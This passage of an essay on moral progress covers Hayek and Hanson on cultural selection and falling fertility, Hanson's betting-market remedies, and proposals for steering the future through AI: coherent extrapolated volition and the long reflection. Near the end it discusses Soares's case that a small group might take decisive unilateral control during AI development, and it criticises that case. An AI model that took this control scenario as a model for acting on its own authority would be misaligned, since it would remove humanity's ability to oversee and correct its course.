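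Wide appeal is still relevant to whether a moral argument is good. An argument that only one camp can accept is unlikely to persuade everyone in Kitcher's idealised meeting. If Kitcher is right about progress, appealing across groups is part of what makes a moral argument good. A realist like Huemer would say only that it may be a sign of a good argument, since people with different biases are less likely to share the same mistake.

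Both views have difficulty when people disagree about who belongs to the group. Abortion has a smaller argument advantage than divorce, probably because people on both sides can appeal to harm. People who disagree about whether a fetus can be wronged will also disagree about whether abortion has a victim, and agreeing that harm is bad does not settle who is right.

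## Falling fertility and selection among whole societies

Norms also spread when the societies that hold them grow while others shrink or collapse, even if nobody changes their mind. Friedrich Hayek thought the most important rules of modern life had spread this way, and that people should therefore be slow to discard them.

### Rules that nobody designed

Hayek set out this view in the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979) and in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that rules such as respecting property, keeping contracts and dealing honestly with strangers came neither from instinct nor from anybody's plan. Some groups happened to adopt them, often for reasons unrelated to their effects. Those groups traded more, fed more people and attracted outsiders, while groups with other rules copied them or died out. A merchant who keeps a promise to a foreigner helps to feed a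 city without understanding how. In Hayek's view, the merchant's rule reflects more knowledge than any planner has, because it has survived a very large number of trials.

Hayek also thought reason depended on tradition more than reformers assume. He wrote that people became intelligent by submitting to new rules, rather than adopting the rules because they were already intelligent. He accepted that a reformer could show that one rule clashed with the rest and replace it, much as Popper recommended, but he thought nobody could design a morality without relying on any inherited rules.

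Hayek's process, unlike Mill's experiments in living, works even if nobody learns anything, so it belongs almost entirely to s in the notation of the opening section. A group can also succeed in spite of a rule, as when footbinding lasted for most of a millennium in one of the world's richest civilisations. Carlos Santana and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that less successful groups usually adopt only some of the winners' customs, so the winners' success may not explain why one custom spread and another did not. In the same year, Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham suggested that self-interested people create rules, partly by working together and partly by coercion. If they are right, an old rule may have lasted because it suited whoever could enforce it.

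### How long selection between groups takes

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) estimated the speed of this process from anthropologists' records of New Guinea, where clans fought one another constantly. Turchin reports the figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18 per cent of clans died out in each 25-year generation. Across the groups studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. A clan typically died out when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans.

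Even these rates produce slow change. Suppose a tenth of clans have a better norm and never die out because of it, while the others die out at the median rate and surviving clans split to replace them. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.833, or 1.2, each generation. The norm takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to reach nine tenths of the clans. If clans with the norm also die out, but at 10 per cent a generation, it takes about 1,400 years. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a norm that benefits groups could spread to most groups in a region in 500 to 1,000 years.

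Turchin thinks even this overstates how much selection there was between cultures. Neighbouring clans shared a language and most of their customs, so when one destroyed another, little culture was lost. New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures there hardly ever died out. He thinks this is because mountains and forest kept the wars small. On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples repeatedly replaced their rivals' languages across thousands of kilometres.

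Selection by extinction therefore cannot explain the changes described in earlier sections. Footbinding collapsed in Tinghsien in about 20 years, and Britain went from its first national campaign against the slave trade to emancipation in about 50. People copied others, argued, or responded to new laws and prices, all of which change norms much faster than the extinction of whole societies does. Hayek's argument may still hold for rules that many societies have tested for a thousand years, but it does not support a norm that became common in 1970.

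### Hanson's four conditions

The economist Robin Hanson worries about those recent norms. He calls a culture adaptive if it helps its members survive and leave successors, and he thinks modern culture is becoming less adaptive. He calls this process cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms that neither selection among cultures nor reason keeps adaptive. His *Maladaptive Culture* describes four conditions that must all hold at once before the change becomes dangerous.

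The results must be hard to observe. Someone who wants to catch more fish can see who catches the most for the least effort and copy their methods. It is harder to see which marriage norms make a society flourish. When results are hard to see, people tend to copy nearly everything about those who seem successful overall, so what they copy depends heavily on whom they consider successful.

The argument also depends on people being unable to try new norms on a small scale. A company can test a new sales method in one office, but someone who wants to marry at 20, in a city where everyone studies and waits until 30, will struggle to find a partner and may lose their friends' respect. Communities also punish people who break their norms. Where a norm can only change for everybody at once, improvement requires selection among whole cultures. That requires many separate cultures and some way for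 the bad ones to disappear, and Hanson lists famine, pandemic, invasion and emigration as ways this can happen.

The argument also requires norms to change quickly while variety and selection are weak. If norms stayed the same, a shortage of cultures would do little harm, because people could keep the norms that competition among their ancestors had produced. Hanson (2026), in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them facing frequent war and hunger. These merged into about a hundred national cultures and then into a few world cultures that are too rich and peaceful to die. Meanwhile, the time the economy takes to double fell from about a thousand years to 20, so the circumstances that norms have to suit now change about 50 times faster.

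His remaining condition is that understanding the consequences is not the main reason people change their norms. If it were, fast change would on average improve norms, and famines would not be needed to correct them.

The argument needs all four conditions, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat it. The claim about variety is fairly easy to attack. The survey evidence showed that countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, which is unexpected if the world is turning into a single culture. Hanson could answer that they all moved within a narrow range compared with the peasant cultures of 1700, and that neighbouring countries became more alike.

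Hanson (2026), in *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, says that weaker selection and a faster-changing world do not seem enough to explain how quickly he thinks cultures have decayed. He suggests that status also played a part. Scientists, engineers and businesspeople gained prestige by innovating, so artists, philosophers and political thinkers began to prize innovation too, in order to keep up. But a philosopher may never find out whether a new theory of marriage works, while an engineer can soon test a new pump. Hanson concludes that people should change things only as fast as they get feedback on the changes. This advice is sensible even if his history is wrong. The history is doubtful because people were arguing for radical changes in religion and politics long before the steam engine.

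### Did copying come before reasoning?

Hanson's view that reason does not govern shared norms rests on a guess about human origins. He thinks only a few genetic changes were needed to turn something like a chimpanzee into an animal that could accumulate culture by copying. These animals could then learn useful mental skills, including reasoning, from one another much faster than they could have acquired them through genetic change. He takes this to be the consensus among researchers on cultural evolution. Hayek expressed a similar idea when he remarked that people became intelligent by submitting to rules.

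Hanson infers from this order of events that labour was divided between reasoning and copying. In a culture that had worked by copying, a new skill like reasoning would probably not have been allowed to overrule everything else. People would have reasoned where reasoning did well, such as in deciding where to set a trap, and copied the rest. They would have kept copying in the choices that were hardest to judge by reasoning, and the long-term effects of shared norms are among the hardest things to judge. He adds that people often use reason only to justify what they have already decided.

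How a practice began is weak evidence of how people use it now. Writing, for example, began largely as a way to keep accounts, and people now use it for love letters. The question is what moves people today, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Sheffield cutlers petitioned against their own commercial interests, and arguments about harm and fairness help to predict which opinions spread. But Brisbane, the South Carolina slaveholder, went on defending slavery after failing to refute the case against it, as Hanson would expect.

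Even if Hanson is wrong and people do choose norms by reasoning about harm and fairness, their norms could still be maladaptive, because a correct argument that a practice is unfair doesn't show whether a society that abandons it will exist in 300 years. Hanson's worry would then survive as a worry about conflict between the norms people have good reason to value and the norms that last, rather than about thoughtless copying.

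### Fertility as the test case

Hanson's main evidence that something has gone wrong is that people are having fewer children. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports that women worldwide had an average of 2.6 children in 2007 and 2.2 in 2025. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who put the global replacement level at 2.20 because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They also think United Nations estimates don't yet reflect recent falls in births in countries such as Egypt and Mexico.

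| | UN 2024 revision, medium projection | UN 2024 revision, low projection | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births per woman, 2026 | 2.23 | not given | at most 2.19 |
| Peak world population | 10.29 billion | 8.95 billion | about 9 billion |
| Year of peak | 2084 | 2053 | about 2056 |

Estimates of world fertility are too uncertain to show whether it has fallen below replacement level, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that the downward trend matters more than the date of the crossing. They found that fertility was falling over the long term in 219 of 236 countries and territories. In 2025 it was 1.51 children per woman in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. If Thai fertility stayed at 0.87, each generation would be about 41 per cent of the size of the one before, and there would be about one grandchild for every six grandparents.

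Hanson expects world population to start falling in about 30 years, which is closer to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's view than to the UN's medium projection. He also expects innovation to slow to a stop afterwards. This is much less certain, because a smaller population could put a larger share of its people into research. In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson also considers that AI systems might replace human workers altogether, in which case the size of the economy would depend little on the number of people.

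### How a small group could take over

Some groups have not followed the trend toward lower fertility. Hanson says that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) double about every 20 years, and that the Amish have done so for over a century. A group that continues to double at this rate multiplies by 32 in a century, by about 1,000 in two centuries and by about 33,000 in three.

Suppose such a group is one ten-thousandth the size of the rest of the population, which neither grows nor shrinks. The group equals the rest in size after 13.3 doublings, or about 266 years, without having to persuade any outsiders. If the rest of the population instead has 1.5 children per woman, with generations 30 years apart, the group catches up in about 200 years.

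The calculation is correct, but it depends on the children staying. If each couple raises six children to adulthood, 85 per cent of them remain in the community, and generations are 27 years apart, then each generation is 2.55 times the size of the last and the community doubles every 20 years. If only half the children stayed, doubling would take 46 years. If only a third stayed, the community would not grow, even with six children per couple.

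Selection through birth rates therefore favours communities that both have many children and keep them as members. A community can keep them by being a good place to live, or by making sure that a 16-year-old knows little about anywhere else and has few skills that would get them work there. When Amish norms spread partly because children leave school at about 14, as in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, their spread is weak evidence that the children would have chosen those norms.

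Growth would also change the group. Amish families don't need to train surgeons because other people do. If half the country were Amish, either some of them would have to stay in school well past 14 or everybody would have fewer doctors. Hanson compares these groups with the early Christians, who he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire. But Christians grew largely by converting adults, and they changed a great deal as they came to include soldiers, landowners and emperors.

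### Does fertility follow economics?

A commenter on Hanson's post objected that fertility is the wrong example of drifting norms because it falls mainly for economic reasons. Fewer children die, children no longer support themselves through farm work, and women can earn as much as men, so a family loses more income when a woman spends a year at home. Japan's birth rate fell because couples there responded to these changes as couples elsewhere had, not because Japan was copying the West.

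Lower child mortality explains a large part of the fall in fertility. A woman who expects all her children to live does not need to have six to be sure that two will survive. But national wealth alone cannot explain why Colombians, who are much poorer than Americans, have fewer children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, insecurity, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and find none of them sufficient by itself. They speculate that modern societies have made it harder to have a large family and easier to live without children.

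Some of that expense comes from norms. Hanson blames long education, intensive parenting, and what he calls capstone marriage, in which people marry only once the rest of their adult life is in place. If every other family pays for tutors, parents who don't may feel they are failing their child. The Amish live in the same national economy as their neighbours in Ohio but have far more children, so norms make a difference. They do so partly by changing how much children cost, since an Amish 15-year-old is working while the neighbours' child still costs money. The economic and cultural explanations are therefore compatible, as they are for footbinding and cotton.

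That leaves open whether the new norms are a mistake. Many people who have fewer children have good reasons, and women who can refuse a sixth pregnancy have a freedom that their great-grandmothers would have valued. So reasons probably helped to select smaller families. But each couple decides for itself, and the effects on pensions, village schools and perhaps invention fall mostly on other people. A norm can spread through individually sensible choices and still produce a result that few people wanted. The equal-sharing kibbutz had the same problem when its most productive members left one by one.

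The timing is also a problem for Hanson's argument. World population rose from about one billion in 1800 to over eight billion today, during the same two centuries in which he thinks culture went wrong. Measured by number of descendants, modern norms did very well until recently. He can reply that new technology produced the growth and hid the damage, but then the falling birth rate could also have causes other than norms.

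### Lasting is not the same as being good

Neither Hayek nor Hanson claims that whatever survives is good. Hayek wrote that cockroaches have also survived for a very long time, and that this gives them no moral value. Hanson lists democracy, pacifism, gender equality, open intellectual inquiry and the rejection of beating children as features of today's culture that were rare in earlier ones. He says that anyone who wants these features to exist in 500 years must combine them with norms that allow a society to last, because only adaptive cultures last.

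The claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how much survival is worth. Suppose a society could guarantee its future by taking girls out of school. Someone who cared about gender equality would not protect equality by agreeing. A free society that shrinks for two centuries may also be better than an unfree one that grows.

Hanson, in *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle*, thinks the biggest obstacle to solving the problem is that people treat their conscience as direct evidence about morality. The ancients, he says, relied more on custom and on how well societies with a given norm had fared. He is right that conscience is unreliable, as John Newton's was when he captained slave ships. But relying on custom and success would not have corrected Newton either, because slavery was ancient and many of the societies that practised it were powerful. The most direct evidence available was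 the experience of the people in the hold, who could have told him what was wrong with slavery.

Conservatives make a related argument that evolution shaped people to care about their own group, so a morality that includes everybody is too demanding. In reply, Buchanan and Powell point out that many people now accept duties to foreigners, severely disabled people and animals, who cannot help the group succeed. Selection for group success does not explain these norms well. Buchanan and Powell think evolution left people with a flexible capacity for morality. In their view, people favour their own group when disease, violence or hunger makes strangers dangerous, but can care about outsiders and examine the norms they grew up with when life is safe.

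This is a good reply to the claim that inclusive norms are impossible, but it also partly supports Hanson. If concern for outsiders depends on safety and prosperity, a society that lets both decline may lose its best norms along with its population. But Buchanan and Powell would conclude that we should protect safety and prosperity rather than restore the old norms.

### Selection by famine and war

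If the problem is that cultures no longer die, one remedy would be to let them die again. Hanson lists this among the "terrible or infeasible options" and is looking for ways to avoid it. It can involve killing on a large scale. Turchin cites an estimate that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men in New Guinea died from causes related to war. Even so, the killing may have produced very little cultural selection, because the clans had much the same culture.

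Most of the people harmed by bad norms also did not choose them. A famine caused by a bad rule about land, for example, kills children first. If progress depends on whether those affected could accept a change, as in Kitcher's account, their deaths cannot be a fair way of finding out that the rule was bad. A society's collapse is also an unreliable sign of bad norms, because a society with excellent norms may fall to a neighbour with more iron or to an unfamiliar disease.

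Emigration, the last item on Hanson's list, differs from the others because a culture can lose members who prefer another one, as in Nozick's framework, without anyone dying. But the cultures people move to today are usually rich ones with low birth rates. If selection by migration and selection by birth rates favour opposite cultures, somebody has to decide which counts as success.

### Hanson's remedies

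Hanson (2026), in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, credits several earlier writers, including the psychologist B. F. Skinner, with the idea that people could steer cultural evolution on purpose. He complains that none of them explains how to stop leaders from pretending to steer it while serving themselves and their allies. His answer relies on betting markets, because traders who are wrong lose money whatever their rank.

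The most ambitious version is futarchy, a form of government Hanson invented. The public chooses a goal that can be measured later, and traders bet on how each policy would affect it. Suppose an asset pays more the better the goal is met, and traders value it at 60 if the government adopts a policy and at 52 if it does not. The government then adopts the policy, and the organisers cancel the bets that were conditional on rejecting it. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson suggests tying such a government to a goal that people would regard as sacred and that a collapsing civilisation could not reach. Polls gave him two candidates: the date when a million people live in space and the date when people achieve physical immortality.

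For smaller groups he proposes markets in a group's future success, with leaders who gain when the price rises and lose their jobs when it falls. Hanson, in *Toward Adaption Futures*, explains how the bets could pay out. Researchers would survey people's habits and beliefs now and again in a century or two. The success of a way of life x is

a(x) = f(x)/n(x)

where n(x) is the share of people who live that way now and f(x) is the share who will do so later. If 2 per cent of people live in one way today and 6 per cent do in 2226, it scores 3. If another way goes from 40 per cent to 20, it scores 0.5. A group with half its members in each scores 1.75. Nobody has to live to 2226 to make money, since a trader can sell to another trader, as people do with shares.

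The third remedy is to let profit-seeking firms run more of life, because Hanson thinks culture evolves healthily in business. Governments might, for example, give parents a share of their children's future taxes, which the parents could sell to investors. If a child eventually pays 400,000 in tax, a 10 per cent share is worth 40,000, before any discount for the wait. This is one of his less drastic ideas, because it changes a single institution and forces nobody to have a child, and a later government could end it for future births. But it would reward parents most for children who are likely to earn a lot, and Hanson expects investors to start shaping how parents raise their children.

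In *Directed Culture Trials* (October 2026), Hanson adds a proposal for producing new norms to choose from. He points out that before launching a product, companies usually test the concept, then a prototype, then the finished product, then run field trials and finally market trials. He wants people to test norms in similar stages. People call an insular group with unusual customs a cult, so this may mean promoting and testing a variety of cults. He accepts that people who break moral norms might occasionally deserve credit for taking part in an experiment, though usually not enough to excuse them.

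This is close to Mill's experiments in living, but with investors and a schedule added. Two of Hanson's own conditions create problems for it. If the norms that matter most can only vary across a whole society, a trial in a small cult will not show how they affect a society. And if their results take a century to appear, the early stages will end long before anyone knows whether the norm worked. Markets might supply a guess in the meantime, but traders have seen very few world cultures succeed or fail, whereas they have seen thousands of companies do so. Hanson raises a similar difficulty, which is that firms' cultures decay even though firms already have share prices and well-paid chief executives. He therefore wants to test first whether markets can help firms.

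Medical trials also have safeguards that trials of moral norms would lack. A patient consents, can withdraw, and agrees with the doctor that the aim is recovery. A child born into a trial of a new moral norm has not consented to it, and her parents may have joined because they reject the aims of everyone outside it.

### Who chooses the measure

Hanson's markets could keep leaders honest about whether they are meeting a goal, but people would still have to choose the goal. His formula compares ways of life by how common they become, so somebody must first decide which of a person's thousands of habits to count and how much weight to give each. A devout community would score differently on a survey with 50 questions about religion and two about science than on a survey with two about religion and 50 about science. Hanson says the measure must be free of any suspicion of bias towards particular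 groups. He calls this a key problem and does not claim to have solved it.

General trends create another difficulty. If the whole world gets richer, and people drink more coffee as they get richer, today's coffee drinkers will score well without having influenced anybody. Hanson would estimate such trends and remove them. But historians disagree about whether people gave up footbinding and slavery because of a general trend or because critics persuaded them, and under Hanson's proposal large sums of money would depend on the answer to such questions. He also suggests publishing up to a dozen separate measures, such as genetic descendants and cultural influence, and letting people combine them as they like. He would include the cultures of future AI systems if these turn out to matter. Publishing several measures is more open than publishing a single score, but a leader whose job depends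 on the price needs one number, so whoever hires the leader must choose it.

A sacred goal fixes the destination even more plainly. If a large country organised its laws around getting a million people into space, citizens who thought the money should go to hospitals would be living under other people's ideal, even if they had lost a fair vote about it. Popper objected to this kind of blueprint. The small groups do better here if adults may join and leave them. But a group that measures its success by its descendants has a reason to make leaving hard, as the arithmetic about the Amish showed.

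One of Hanson's recent suggestions, in *Cultural Scope*, needs no measure of success. He proposes that the largest cultures settle fewer things for everyone, so that more norms can vary locally and people can compare the results. Firms already vary in this way, and he thinks drift does less damage when fewer norms drift together. He admits that nobody understands very well what determines how much a culture settles. Local variation also has limits. Towns can differ over how long children stay at school or when people usually marry, but a town that could opt out of the ban on slavery would be making that choice for the people it enslaved.

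## Extrapolated volition and the long reflection: one deliberation for all humanity

Hanson's betting markets need somebody to choose what counts as success. Two older proposals try to avoid this by leaving the choice to humanity as a whole, under better conditions than people have now. In extrapolated volition, an AI system works out what everyone would want if they were wiser. In the long reflection, people make the world safe and then debate for centuries or longer before doing anything irreversible. Both proposals leave the destination open, but each would run a single process for everybody, and nobody could leave it for another.

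### What people would want if they were wiser

The first proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded an institute to work on making very powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want his volition. To extrapolate it, an AI would start from a model of Fred's mind and predict what he would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky proposed doing this for everyone alive, and set these conditions:

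- People would know more. Fred would know where the diamond is.
- They would think faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. Someone planning an elaborate contraption to reach a banana would see the easy way to do it.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition does not include the murder.
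- They would have grown up further together. The AI would predict how people change one another's minds, and not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.
- The AI would act only where its predictions converge. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it would keep their options open.
- It would also act only where different people's wishes agree.
- People's own wishes would determine which of their desires count and how the AI interprets them. If they turned out to want a different procedure, or none, the AI would replace itself or shut down.

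Besides using predictions, this differs from a vote by taking into account how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of people could block a vague and confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to make it happen, especially when the AI is predicting people so much wiser that nobody today would understand them. He had second thoughts about building these rules in from the start, because they might make a bad procedure hard to replace. He expected a good deal of agreement, partly because the opposing wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of those who care about everyone add up.

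He wanted to keep programmers from deciding humanity's fate. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. Telling them to adopt American values would be useless, but they might agree to consult everyone's wiser self, and they would want him to do the same. For this reason he refused to write in even a bill of rights, saying that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

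The procedure resembles Kitcher's idealised meeting, but without human participants. Mill wanted people to try out ways of life and argue about the results, whereas here the AI would predict both the trials and the argument. Such predictions are difficult. The founders of the kibbutz knew their own members well, yet misjudged how communal life would change them. A norm could also be chosen on its merits without any living person having heard the reasons. Yudkowsky preferred this because he guessed that an AI that displayed its reasoning would harm people, who he thought should work out their own philosophies. He hoped it would provide emergency help and a few background rules without running their lives.

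### Where the choices come back

Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Somebody has to decide whose minds to include. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes every living human but leaves out animals and the dead. It argues that if animals deserve protection, people's wiser selves will see this and protect them, whereas the extrapolated wishes of a wasp or a wolf might be horrifying. It leaves out the dead because they cannot object or withdraw their support. Making inclusion depend on the power to do so would have excluded most enslaved people in 1800. Yet the account does include infants and tribes that have never heard of AI, because ignoring them would be unfair. A commenter on Arbital lists other possibilities, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting future generations,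 and doubts that any of these is so obvious that everyone would settle on it.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as improving a mind. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist curious about how a mathematical game behaves. The scientist's education gave her different wants, not a better way to become chief, and another education would have given her other wants. Infants are a more extreme case. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something its parents would not recognise. He would let the majority's wishes protect the baby's normal development, which is sensible, but the standard for improvement then comes from the adults.

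The third choice is what counts as agreement. Suppose 60 people vaguely want something and 10 firmly oppose it. If a firm wish weighs seven times as much as a vague one, the 10 prevail by 70 to 60, but if it weighs five times as much they lose by 50 to 60. Bargaining between the extrapolated people would avoid setting a weight, but then the result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. One proposal is to pick a person at random and let them decide everything. Suppose 99 people in 100 want a pleasant future, worth 1 to each of them, while the hundredth wants to torture the rest, which is worth −100 to each victim. Without a bargain, each of the 99 can expect

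0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so they would give the hundredth person the whole future to avoid being tortured. Thomas Cederborg raised this problem, and Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that it rules out the random draw.

The programmers could look at the result before letting the AI act on it, but then they would be tempted to change it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at the future it has chosen, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. As a compromise, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 letting the programmers, or a single judge they appoint, stop the AI but not steer it. Arbital goes further and proposes giving the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors a veto over everyone else's, in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. That is a reasonable precaution, but it gives the builders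 back some of the special influence they were supposed to give up.

### Three people, two answers

An invented example shows how much can depend on the method even when everyone agrees whose minds count. Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people in the world, and the question is whether to allow a treatment that stops ageing. Ana wants it because she wants to live longer. Ben also wants to live longer but opposes the treatment because he thinks it is dangerous. Chloe opposes it because she thinks a life needs an end. The treatment is in fact safe. Suppose also that people who spend many years together all come to accept the majority's answer and the reasons for it.

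The AI has to predict what the three would want if they knew more and had grown up further together. It can apply these two changes in either order.

| | Today | Facts first, then years together | Years together first, then facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |

If they learn the facts first, Ben changes his mind, and he and Ana persuade Chloe. If they grow up together first, Ana is outnumbered, and she and Ben come to share Chloe's belief that a life needs an end, so learning that the treatment is safe no longer matters to them. Either way, the AI finds unanimous agreement.

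Yudkowsky suggested trying a second order only if the first produced no agreement. Here the first always produces agreement, so the programmers decide the matter when they choose which order to put first. A defender could say that the AI should instead run both orders and leave the matter open, since they disagree. The AI could also ask the three which order they would prefer, but whichever order it uses to predict their answer, they may prefer that one because it led to their opinion. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and did not mind if all of them were good places to live, but Ana might object because she dies of old age in one of them.

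The example depends on people conforming. If people wish they were less easily swayed, the AI could leave conformity out. But it would then have to separate conforming to others from learning from them, which is as hard as separating r from s in the opening section's model.

### Safety first, then debate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that people should do the deliberating themselves. His plan, quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy its potential is low and stays low. People then work out what kind of future would be best, during the long reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve it. William MacAskill has promoted the idea with Ord. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea,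 a society on track for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He thinks this would be time well spent if humanity might last billions of years. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. So people today are probably making mistakes just as bad, and they should find them before doing anything irreversible.

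A debate of that length is unlikely to finish unless the risk of catastrophe is extremely low. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 90 per cent chance, people would have to keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 95,000.

In a July 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord told a critic, the computer scientist Wei Dai, that he sees the reflection as a continuation of the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved morality over three thousand years. He thinks formalising it might get people stuck. So the debate itself would be open and decentralised, but people would have to jointly control the timing of a few irreversible steps.

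### Who would stop the impatient?

Stocker doubts that anyone could make the world safe without first making the kind of decision the reflection is meant to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single power with all the weapons. He also expects somebody to break the pause. If the first group to settle the galaxy stands to gain most, each group has a reason to go early, and a stronger reason if it expects others to. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. He adds that most participants would be making sacrifices for descendants further from them in time than we are from the builders of the Pyramids.

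Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that even more power would be required. Within a few decades, he argues, ordinary choices about technology, work and family add up to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war.

Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed to stop all change. They would delay only radical steps, such as building an AI far more capable than people or spreading across the galaxy, and only until people had found the risk to be low or unavoidable. This answers most of Hanson's objection but not Stocker's, because somebody must still enforce the delay everywhere. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a group evaded it, the pause would be as unlikely to last 10,000 years as a world with the same yearly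 risk of catastrophe would be to survive that long. A single gap in enforcement can be enough, as it was for slave traders who flew the flags of countries that had no such treaty with Britain.

Ord's looser version also leaves other kinds of selection in place. A minority that kept growing as fast as the Amish could outnumber everyone else within a few centuries, so over 10,000 years birth rates could determine who is still in the debate, regardless of anyone's arguments. Preventing this would require control over how many children people have, which is much closer to the government Hanson fears.

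### Would the debate end, and would people agree?

Hanson also worries that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the pause might last forever. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* finds this worrying but prefers it to extinction. The commenter adds that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly, so people seem well suited to a static world. That makes the pause easier to keep up but Hanson's fear more plausible.

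Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks a long debate could go wrong early and stay wrong, because people are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate, and often treat morality as a contest for status. He considers these flaws a bigger problem than a lack of time to think. Ord agrees about many of them and would make correcting them part of the reflection. But Dai thinks humanity cannot be secure until it has largely corrected itself, while Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first and expects people to notice the slower traps in time.

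Ord's main evidence is the moral progress of the past three thousand years, but it may not apply to the long reflection. Many rival societies existed during that time, and none could end moral debate for all the others. Mill thought Europe had kept improving for that reason. In a world coordinated well enough to enforce the pause, a single mistake might spread everywhere.

Even an honest debate might not produce agreement. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge if there is a correct moral view. Stocker follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that good ways of life can be incompatible. He says that after two thousand years of argument, nobody has built a state on classical ideals without violating Christian ones. A commenter on Dai's post adds that what people conclude depends on the order in which they learn things, as it did for Ana, Ben and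 Chloe. National values have moved apart since 1981, but this does not settle the matter because four decades is very short compared with the period Ord has in mind.

Defenders can answer that agreement matters more on some questions than on others. People may never agree on the best way to live, but a large enough universe has room for many ways, and they are more likely to agree that slavery is wrong. This answer works for people whose wishes are mainly about their own lives, but not for someone who wants nobody anywhere to keep slaves or cut a child. The commenter on Arbital points out that such wishes about the whole world almost necessarily conflict.

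### Leaving no fingerprints

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led Yudkowsky's institute, argues that no competent worldwide collaboration is managing the development of AI, so the few people in a position to prevent a catastrophe may have to take some decisive step alone. But he thinks it would be wrong for them to decide how the future goes. In his view, they should remove the danger and then hand that decision to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and that it would be one if any modern society did so.

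Soares is fairly confident that such a group would give up its power. He argues that anyone competent enough to succeed would probably see the danger of imposing their own views, and that the researchers he knows take moral humility for granted. He guesses that extrapolating his wishes alone would give almost the same result as extrapolating everyone's, because his wiser self would choose to consult everybody.

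Good intentions are weak protection here. Many British abolitionists were sincere, but Britain still annexed Lagos. A group that takes control to end an emergency also decides when the emergency is over. Mill's benevolent despot poses the same problem.

One commenter on Soares's essay objects that "there is no neutral procedure" to hand the future to, because every way of letting values develop favours some values, and the people who choose it are following their own. The commenter doesn't consider this a disaster, provided that those people admit it and choose well. A defender of Soares replies that present-day morality is better than the Romans' without being neutral, and that it could develop because the Romans had not fixed theirs. Both are right. Whoever designs the process will influence the result, but only some designs let later generations remove that influence.

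### Is imposing a procedure moral imperialism?

A believer may hold that scripture determines what is right, whatever people would wish. Yudkowsky answers that if the scripture is the source of all goodness, wiser people will come to see this, so the believer loses nothing by agreeing to the extrapolation. But that makes human judgment the test of scripture, which is what the believer rejects. Therefore, not everybody already shares the values in the procedure. If a small group imposed the procedure on people who had not accepted it, that would fit the definition of moral imperialism, even if the group had no particular result in mind.

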